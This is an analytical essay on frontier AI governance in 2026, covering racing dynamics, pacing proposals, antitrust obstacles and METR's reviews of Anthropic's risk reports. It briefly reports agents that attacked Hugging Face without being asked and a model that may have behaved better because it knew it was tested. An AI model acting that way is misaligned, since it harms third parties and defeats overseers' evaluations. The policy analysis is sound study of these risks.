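News of the reversal came on 11 October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles for getting ministers and technology executives talking. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

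The administration may have had an honest reason, such as limiting a dangerous model to a few people until officials had examined it. But fewer experts examined the models as a result, and it took diplomacy to restore access that a rule should have guaranteed. The episode is evidence against trusting a government with unchecked power over testing. It is weaker evidence against a regulator established by law, because the White House interfered without any such law. Britain could reduce its dependence by making early access a condition of selling a model there, though a developer might respond by launching in Britain last.

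Anthropic's other dealings with Washington give more cause for worry. By April 2026 the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, even as the National Security Agency was reportedly using its Mythos model. That month the Commerce Department also reportedly dropped Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as director of CAISI while Burns was already being hired, and chose a former Energy Department official. Transformer, which reported these events, gives no motive for the change. Still, a licensing office in the Commerce Department would be open to pressure from a president who had quarrelled with a developer or was friendly with its rival.

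The usual protections against political abuse of this power are published criteria, written reasons, a fixed term for the head of the agency and a quick appeal to a court. They would make an abuse visible and give the company a remedy, though they would not stop a determined president. Governments can also divide the power by having independent testers publish their findings while only the regulator can block a model. A politically motivated refusal or approval will then visibly contradict the published evidence.

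### Competition between countries

A national regulator can bind only companies that operate in its territory. In April the Chinese developer DeepSeek described its V4 model as three to six months behind the frontier. A short review before release need not interrupt research, but Amodei's waiting period would. A 90-day wait would use up half of a six-month lead and all of a three-month one.

Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, but he still thinks some slowing is necessary. The policy researcher Helen Toner gave one reason for slowing when she told the Senate that the winner of an AI race between America and China would be the AI. If nobody can control the systems, building them first brings little benefit. This argument is strong where the danger is loss of control, but weaker for ordinary military or economic advantage, where being first does help. A regulator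 would have to weigh the risk of losing control against the advantage of being first each time it considered a long delay.

### An international body

Global rules would remove much of this difficulty. The scientists' October 2026 letter asked for an international body to set containment standards. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants "a single set of global principles and standards" and plans to make it the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency, LBC reports. Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in the technology.

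An international body would have no police and could not switch off a model. It could write standards, inspect companies where governments let it in, and announce who had failed, but its member states would have to impose any penalty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the 2025 paper that proposed release gate regulation, suggests, as a penalty, barring countries from importing advanced chips unless an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency has certified their systems of regulation.

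That would be a real sanction for most countries, since few can make such chips. It would be weakest against China, which has its own chip industry, and it would depend on effective export controls. In the first week of December 2026, members of Congress were questioning Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether the company's chips had reached China through a firm called Megaspeed. America would also have to submit its own developers to inspection, or China would have little reason to accept the same.

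Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed a smaller measure that needs no sanctions, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. She wants a secure line to China, like the Cold War hotline with Moscow, for use when an AI incident threatens either country. The line could not prevent a bad release, but using it would be in both governments' own interest.

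## Whether competition makes developers spend less on safety

Bengio's case for binding rules depends on the claim that a careful AI developer falls behind careless ones. If that is wrong, a company can be cautious on its own without falling behind, and leaving safety to the developers becomes much easier to defend. In 2026 many people inside the companies said the claim is true, but they can also use it as an excuse for not slowing down, so their word alone isn't enough to establish it.

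### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out a simple mathematical version of the claim in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has some level of ability, which chance decides.
- Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
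- A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' safety levels make no difference.

In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, a working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The value of a rival's success depends on the level of enmity between teams. At the model's highest level of enmity, a rival's success is worth 0, so a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

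In that case, suppose ability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by 0.01, its score and its chance of winning both rise by 0.01. A win is worth *s* on average, so the team gains 0.01 × *s*. But with *n* teams, it would have won one race in *n* anyway, and in those races the probability of a disaster is now 0.01 higher, so it loses 0.01 × 1/*n*. As long as *s* is above 1/*n*, the gain is larger than the loss, and the team benefits from lowering its safety level further.

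Teams stop cutting safety when each chooses a safety level of *s* = 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams. This is the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Two teams each choose 0.5, which makes the chance of disaster 50%, while five teams each choose 0.2, which makes it 80%.

Both teams in a two-team race would prefer the race to be safer. The table shows what happens if they promise each other a safety level of 0.9 and team A breaks the promise.

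| Safety levels | A expects | B expects | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep to 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 10% |
| A secretly drops to 0.75, B stays at 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 20% |
| Both end up at 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |

When A drops to 0.75, it wins unless B's ability is more than 0.15 higher, so its chance of winning rises from 50% to 64%. That slightly more than makes up for the greater danger of a disaster. B, which has kept its word, loses over a quarter of what it expected. If B finds out, its best reply is to drop to about 0.65. A's best reply to that is about 0.59, and both keep dropping towards 0.5.

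### What a checker adds

A gains only about 0.03 by cheating, so a fairly small penalty would stop it if somebody could detect the drop. B has no reason to believe A's assurance that it is still at 0.9, because A would say the same after dropping to 0.75.

The fine needed to deter cheating is small relative to the prize, but it could still exceed what the law allows. In a hypothetical race where winning safely is worth $100 billion, A would gain about $2.9 billion by cheating. An inspector who caught half of all cheats would need to impose a fine of nearly $6 billion to make cheating unprofitable. The European AI Act's rules for general-purpose models cap the fine at $600 million for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion. A fine based on present turnover may therefore be too weak when developers are racing for much larger future profits. A regulator that can block the release takes away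 part of the prize.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The figure of 1/*n* is easy to remember and easy to take too seriously. Any one of the following changes would double the safety level, so that two teams would choose complete safety and five would choose 0.4:

- **Less enmity.** A rival's success is worth half as much to a team as its own.
- **More difference in skill.** Ability ranges from 0 to 2, so a team gains less from cutting corners because skill decides more of the races.
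- **Safety work that helps the product.** Half of the speed that a team gives up for safety comes back because the work also improves its AI.

Armstrong and colleagues consider the first two, but the third contradicts their assumption that all safety work slows a team down. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, objects that developers need some safety for their systems to work in the real world at all. This is plainly true of today's products. For example, a programming agent that deletes its user's files is unsafe and hard to sell, so a developer will pay to fix it even in a fierce race.

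But buyers have little reason to reward safety work that mainly protects people other than themselves, such as testing whether a model would help someone make biological weapons. Competition may therefore leave some kinds of safety work well funded and others neglected, and a company's total safety budget would not show which were neglected.

The race also ends after one round, with one winner. Real developers release a new AI model every few months, and a company that cuts corners may face distrustful customers, lawsuits or a new law within months. That should make them more careful than the teams in the race model. By contrast, at the highest enmity in the race model, a disaster is no worse for a team than losing, so the team has less reason to be careful.

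A later model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, allows for costlier disasters. As The New Indian Express describes in *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, losing control of an AI can cost the two players more than winning would have gained them. Their choices depend on that cost, on the gap between them, on how much the winner gains, and on how sure they are that the prize exists at all. There are four possible outcomes:

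- Both players pause.
- Both race.
- Both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will take advantage.
- The leader pauses while the player behind sprints to catch up.

Even selfish players don't always race. Agreement is hardest when winning is worth the most, and politicians tend to describe AI as that kind of race. President Trump has said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." If both sides believe that, they have much less reason to pause, whether or not it is true.

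### Why more information can make a race worse

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about how able each team is. In the two-team case above, the chance of disaster is 50% when neither team knows either team's ability. It rises to 67% if each team knows its own ability, whether or not it also knows the other's. With five teams, it rises from 80% to 83%.

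When abilities are public, the size of the leading team's lead limits how safe it can be, so closer races are more dangerous. At the highest enmity, a team that is ahead by 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.5, and a team that is ahead by 0.1 chooses 0.1. If the leader were more careful, the second team would have reason to cut corners and overtake it.

AI developers know a good deal about one another because they can test each other's public models on the day of release, though they can only guess at what rivals are using internally. The leading developers are also close in capability. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress and that the others will struggle to catch up. In the race model, two contenders are safer than five, but two evenly matched ones could still be very reckless.

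Sharing information about models' abilities speeds up the race, so there is a reason to keep it private. But an agreement to be careful requires information about safety. An outside checker could confirm that a company has finished its promised tests without telling rivals how capable its next model is.

### Rules that depend on what rivals do

Some developers' safety rules take into account what their rivals do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It also said that the adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that its safeguards would remain more protective than the rival's.

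OpenAI has a sensible reason for such a clause, since refusing to give instructions for a cyberattack protects few people if anyone can already get them from a rival's model. But if every developer had the same clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them. Each of the others would lower its standard while staying a little stricter than the company that moved before it, much like the descent from 0.9 to 0.5.

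In an essay on AI systems that build their own successors, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's reason for not going first, which is that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider discussion that is missing.

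Anthropic has meanwhile sped up. METR estimated that in October 2026, a month after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The call may still have been sincere, since a team in the race model can want everyone to choose 0.9 and still choose 0.5 because it doesn't trust the others. But Anthropic's worries evidently did not slow it down on their own, as they would have to under a policy that relies on developers' good intentions.

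### Developers that gave something up

There is also evidence against the race model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected companies, although it could have sold the model much more widely. This presumably reduced its revenue, which a company concerned only with the next quarter would be unlikely to accept.

In the race model, though, a team falls behind when it slows its development, and keeping a finished model off the market doesn't necessarily slow development. Anthropic could still use Mythos internally, including to help with research. Its decision to keep Mythos off the market therefore shows that a leading developer will give up some sales for safety, but it is much weaker evidence that one will give up its position in the race.

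The Chinese developer Moonshot made a different sacrifice when it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Developers advertise with such scores, so by changing the model itself, Moonshot accepted a visible disadvantage.

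Moonshot could probably tolerate the loss in performance. The new model still did far better than its predecessor, which scored 33%, and most customers don't buy a model to break into computers. Moonshot also planned to let anyone download the weights. After that it could no longer monitor users or block requests, so removing the ability beforehand was one of the few precautions available. Still, the company chose to make its model somewhat worse at something measurable while trying to catch up with the Americans, which is inconsistent with a strict version of the race model.

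OpenAI's decision in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra belongs with these cases. But it came after a public scandal, when releasing the model might have hurt the company more than holding it back.

Amodei calls his general explanation for such behaviour a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down what attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He thinks the same sometimes happens with customers and the media. In the race model, safety would then raise a team's score by attracting the people who make the team faster.

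This is one executive's account of his own company's influence, but there was an example in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly said that OpenAI would do so too. Companies evidently do copy good practices as well as bad ones. It is less clear whether they would copy a more burdensome one. Outside evaluators take up some staff time and may embarrass the company, but they don't require it to slow development.

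### The employees' statement

In July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which eventually had more than 1,171 signatures. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve too fast for anyone to understand or control. They added that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration." They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace.

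The signatories included people with authority, such as Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, put the point more bluntly: "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" (quoted in Business Standard, *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*).

The signatories know how their companies make decisions, so their testimony is worth more than an outsider's guess. But their statement asked only for the means to slow down later, not for anyone to slow down now. The Decoder reports in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that Danny Sawyer of Google signed although he thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines,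 wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in.

OpenAI and Anthropic both responded warmly to employees' call for a slowdown. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in an interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Hadas Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Meta declined to comment.

### Amodei's essay

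Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of powerful models from the weak ones of 2023. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

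He did not propose to stop training models. He wanted developers to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company, with access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
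3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that both sides comply.

The steps match the race model fairly well. Outside evaluators would make it harder for a developer to drop secretly from 0.9 to 0.75, and the agreements would set the level that everyone keeps to. Tellingly, the only step Anthropic took alone was the first, which does not require it to slow down. Amodei hoped that an extra year or two, used properly, would greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

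Verification is harder at the later steps. The New Indian Express compares the problem with the 1963 nuclear test ban, which covered tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, because other countries could not detect underground tests from a distance. A data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. An agreement on pace therefore needs people inside the companies, or some other way to see what the computers are doing.

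### How rivals and governments responded

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all supported Amodei within days. Musk's first response was "Dario is right", which Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* sensibly does not treat as an endorsement of the whole plan. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Companies would then still race as fast as before internally, and the race might even become more dangerous because fewer outsiders would know what the newest models can do.

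Sceptics noted that a coordinated slowdown would suit Anthropic, which was proposing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives are the problem but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. If every developer slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead. Amodei himself says one advantage of coordination is that developers would gain time without giving up their commercial position. Anthropic's concern may still be sincere, since a leader who feared a disaster would propose the same thing, but the proposal is weak evidence of how much Anthropic would sacrifice.

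Trump rejected the idea and called the prospect of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX", according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* in Tom's Hardware. China Daily, a state newspaper, compared the plan to a club that had drafted its rules before announcing the guest list. The Chinese had some reason for suspicion, because Amodei was asking America to slow down while also seeking to protect its lead through tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips to China.

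The White House accord at the end of September took up Amodei's idea of outside checks, but none of the four controls quoted in The Western Journal limits how fast a company may develop its models. Audits can show whether companies keep to a safety level, but somebody still has to set one that is high enough, which is the harder problem in the race model.

### The antitrust problem

An agreement to slow down may also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against the harm, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues that a joint pause could easily count as an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be promising one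 another not to develop or release products.

He considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers stop work on a type of model once one of them finds a dangerous ability in it. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the risk is low, since there is no agreement. But any company can carry on.
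- If each company separately hires the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend. One company's failed test would still hold up another company's product.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement, a court might condemn it without hearing the safety argument.

A pause works best if the companies commit to it, notify one another, verify compliance and punish cheats, but each of these steps would help to prove in court that they had an agreement. Safety may also be a poor defence. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

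On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They argued that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, and that competitors cannot legally "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as CBS News reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

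According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs relied almost entirely on the executives' public statements. They did not claim that the safety worries were fake. Amodei had written that the government would need to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman then said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk, and the companies' decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent.

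Whether the companies need an antitrust waiver depends on what they want to do. Lehane saw no need for one just to talk about safety, and several antitrust experts pointed out that the authorities already allow competitors to share information about cybersecurity, as The Indian Express reports in *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic had already tested each other's models in 2025. The law is a much bigger obstacle to an agreement on development speed than to shared tests or warnings.

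Even a doubtful antitrust case can worry a company's lawyers, because a plaintiff who wins can collect three times its losses. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust law may stop companies from cooperating even where cooperation would clearly do good.

Ashley Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators tried to add such an exemption to the annual defence bill. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration was hostile to the idea. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation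 and an antitrust exemption together. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to rules written by a few companies with similar commercial interests.

It is reasonable to suspect that safety agreements between AI developers could hide collusion. Armstrong and colleagues recommend that teams merge, share discoveries and become less hostile to one another, and a cartel would do much the same. If companies are allowed to agree in private on how fast to improve their products, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether an agreement is meant to improve safety or to save money and keep rivals out.

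A law would avoid most of this. Felstead points out that if Congress required developers to stop when their models reached certain thresholds, a company that obeyed would not be conspiring with anyone. This is a practical argument for a public regulator over self-regulation, because the government can order a slowdown that the companies may be forbidden to arrange themselves. Amodei has come to a similar view. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a piece in The American Conservative that attacks his plan, quotes him as calling regulation the most effective method of pacing because it also covers companies that won't cooperate. His second essay, in November, mainly outlined legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

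### Evidence that would settle the question

Developers' conduct in 2026 fits a moderate version of the race model, in which they accept some losses for safety but avoid falling behind. It also fits a less flattering explanation, that they would have moved just as fast without rivals because they wanted the money or the technology. If so, easing competition would do little good. Executives' statements can't show which explanation is right, because a company would blame its rivals in either case.

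Records of how companies prepare their releases could help test the race model, which predicts that a developer will test for less time, or leave more known problems unfixed, when a rival is close behind. For example, a company might spend ten weeks testing an AI system when its nearest rival is six months behind, but four weeks on an equally dangerous system when the gap is one month. A pattern like that over many releases would be strong evidence for the race model. Finding that testing took about as long whatever the gap would cast serious doubt on it. It would be best to compare releases from the same company, because companies differ in staff, money and attitudes to risk. The comparison would also have to allow for better tools, since a team that automates its tests may do more in four weeks than it used to do in ten.

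A single decision could also be informative if it set the developer back enough. Suppose a developer in a close race stopped training its next model for three months, or stopped using it internally, because of a safety problem, while its main rival carried on. If outside evaluators confirmed that the work had stopped, this would be much stronger evidence against the race model than a delayed release. No developer discussed here has done this yet. Several have held a finished model back from the public, and Anthropic has said it would expect to pause if the other developers did.

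## How reliable developers' promises and reports have been

If competition makes developers cut corners, they may also promise more than they do and overstate how safe their models are. Anyone can compare a company's promises with what it later publishes. But to check a company's account of a risk, an outsider needs roughly the same evidence the company has, and few outsiders have had access to it.

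### The promises of 2023

By July 2024, sixteen companies had signed the eight safety commitments that the Biden White House first obtained a year earlier. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the companies had kept them. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders red-team its models, and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 answers. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

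A company got a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised. It got no point if the documents were vague or didn't address the promise.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes the largest American developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

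The companies did worst on protecting their model weights against theft, with an average score of 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Only Anthropic mentioned a programme for catching employees who might steal or leak the weights. The next weakest commitment was rewarding outsiders who report faults, with an average of 34%. By contrast, all sixteen companies had published what their models can do, information they also use to sell the models.

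A company could miss a point without breaking a promise, because only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything. A company might guard its weights well but keep its methods secret to avoid helping thieves. Some signatories hardly develop models at all. But as Wang and colleagues point out, at least one company had published something on each of the security questions, so the need for secrecy can't justify all of the zeros.

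The scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child exploitation. Companies that make no audio or image models passed by default on most of the questions about labelling AI-made audio and images, which helped raise that commitment's average to 92%.

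Even a perfect score would not show that the promises changed what companies did, since a company may promise what it was going to do anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish what they have done about a promise roughly six months after making it. Someone will probably have to score compliance with the White House accord of September 2026 as well.

### What the two indices grade

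Two regular indices cover more recent conduct. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and a voluntary company survey. The table shows some of their grades beside the White House scores.

| Company | White House promises, end of 2024 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Information sharing | Existential safety |
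|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | C | B- | D |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | did not sign | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | did not sign | D- | D | F |
| xAI | did not sign | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | did not sign | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | did not sign | F | D- | F |

All nine companies got a better grade for sharing information than for "existential safety", which covers whether a company is prepared to keep control of much more powerful systems.

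The other, narrower index is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored thirteen companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about building their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may be due to new questions and the addition of xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. xAI scored 14, and according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, it shared nothing about its training data, its models' risks or what it does to reduce them.

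The transparency index measures disclosure, so a company that says nothing about a question loses the point, however good its practice is. The safety index relies more on its reviewers' judgment, but reviewers have little to praise when a company publishes little and ignores the survey. In addition, 10 of the safety index's 37 indicators are about information sharing.

Developers' willingness to answer also varies in ways that have little to do with safety. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies, including Meta and Amazon, wrote their own reports for the transparency index, while the index's staff had to write the other six. Anthropic's report was among those six, although the safety index gave the company the best grade for information sharing.

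So a high score mainly means that a company has told the public a lot. This is useful because outsiders can only criticise policies they can see, and a company with nothing to publish may have nothing in place. But the grades don't certify how safely any model behaves in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions.

### Filters that were off for eleven months

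Anthropic announced filters against biological weapons alongside Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Fifteen months later, the company disclosed that the filters had not been running on conversations with its contractors from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Contractors are presumably less dangerous than anonymous members of the public, but Anthropic's own policy required this safeguard, and it had a gap for almost a year. Outside reviewers who work from public documents had no way of knowing about it. In July 2026, a month before the disclosure, the safety index gave Anthropic its best grade for safety frameworks, a B-.

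The public found out about the lapse from Anthropic's own risk report, which counts in favour of such reports. But disclosure can also make honest companies look worse than secretive ones, because reviewers would not have known to mark down a developer that had the same lapse and kept quiet about it or never noticed it.

### Promises that companies withdrew

A developer can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. The safety index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it with anything lasting.

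Some revisions are sensible, for instance when a rule depends on a test that turned out to measure nothing useful. But if a company promises to pause when its models become dangerous, then drops the promise as they approach that point, a count of broken promises will not include it. The people who relied on the promise will still be no better off than if the company had broken it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

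The best evidence on accuracy comes from METR, a nonprofit evaluator that has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In March 2026, METR (2026) assessed the company's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its developer's wishes. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it found several steps of the argument weak. Its main worry was that the model might have behaved better because it realised it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed.

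In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report about AI that automates AI research. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. After discussions about changes, METR wrote an updated review and expected the public report to change similarly.

In its reviews, METR mostly agreed with Anthropic about how large the danger was. That could be reassuring, but a company will use much the same argument for its next model, which will be more capable. If the argument is weak, the company may keep concluding that the danger is low after that has stopped being true.

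### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the period up to 15 July. The company's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Whether these measures are already due therefore depends on whether the speed-up has reached a factor of two.

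The public report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this report with a private version that METR had seen, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

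In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the company had plausibly already crossed its threshold by then. METR wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

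Strictly speaking, Anthropic wrote nothing false, since 1.97 is less than 2 and its staff believed the true figure was probably lower. It also gave METR the private report, which made the comparison possible. But the public version left out the admission that mattered most for the threshold, and this made the company look further from it. Someone who read only the public report would have had no reason to ask whether the extra safeguards were already due.

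### How METR measured the acceleration

On the same day METR published its own estimate, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It had spent eleven weeks going through Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff, though it did not try out the unreleased models. The main calculation went roughly like this:

1. Take a single score for each Anthropic model that combines its results on many benchmarks. Anthropic has its own version of such a score, based on one by the research group Epoch AI.
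2. Plot the scores against time. For a model that the company never released, use the date when most of its employees could start using it.
3. Compare how steeply the scores rose before and after October 2025.

The scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa notes that the estimate could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR, which also drew on interviews and internal data, judged overall that the pace had about doubled on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and not everyone on the team agreed.

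METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. Its rough guess was that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration by October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The estimate may also be too high. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that a computer can mark, and progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before October 2025, which would make normal progress afterwards look fast. The estimate is for October 2026, three months after the period the August report covers, so it doesn't by itself prove that report wrong. The 1.97 in the private version is better evidence on that point.

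The choice of models also affected the estimate. Anthropic's earlier system card for Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae reports that METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that with public models alone, one could still have argued that the trend had jumped once in spring 2026 and otherwise not changed. An outsider with only public data could therefore have reached the wrong conclusion even with a sound analysis.

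A developer can also choose which of many figures to report. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because emoji votes aren't measurements and a researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for experiments to run. But a company could have quoted the 12 to impress investors, or "less than 2" to calm regulators, without inventing either figure.

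METR's figure is itself hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Anthropic says that it has met the threshold

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the safety policy, replied to METR on the day its findings came out. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the company would soon report on its compliance with the policy.

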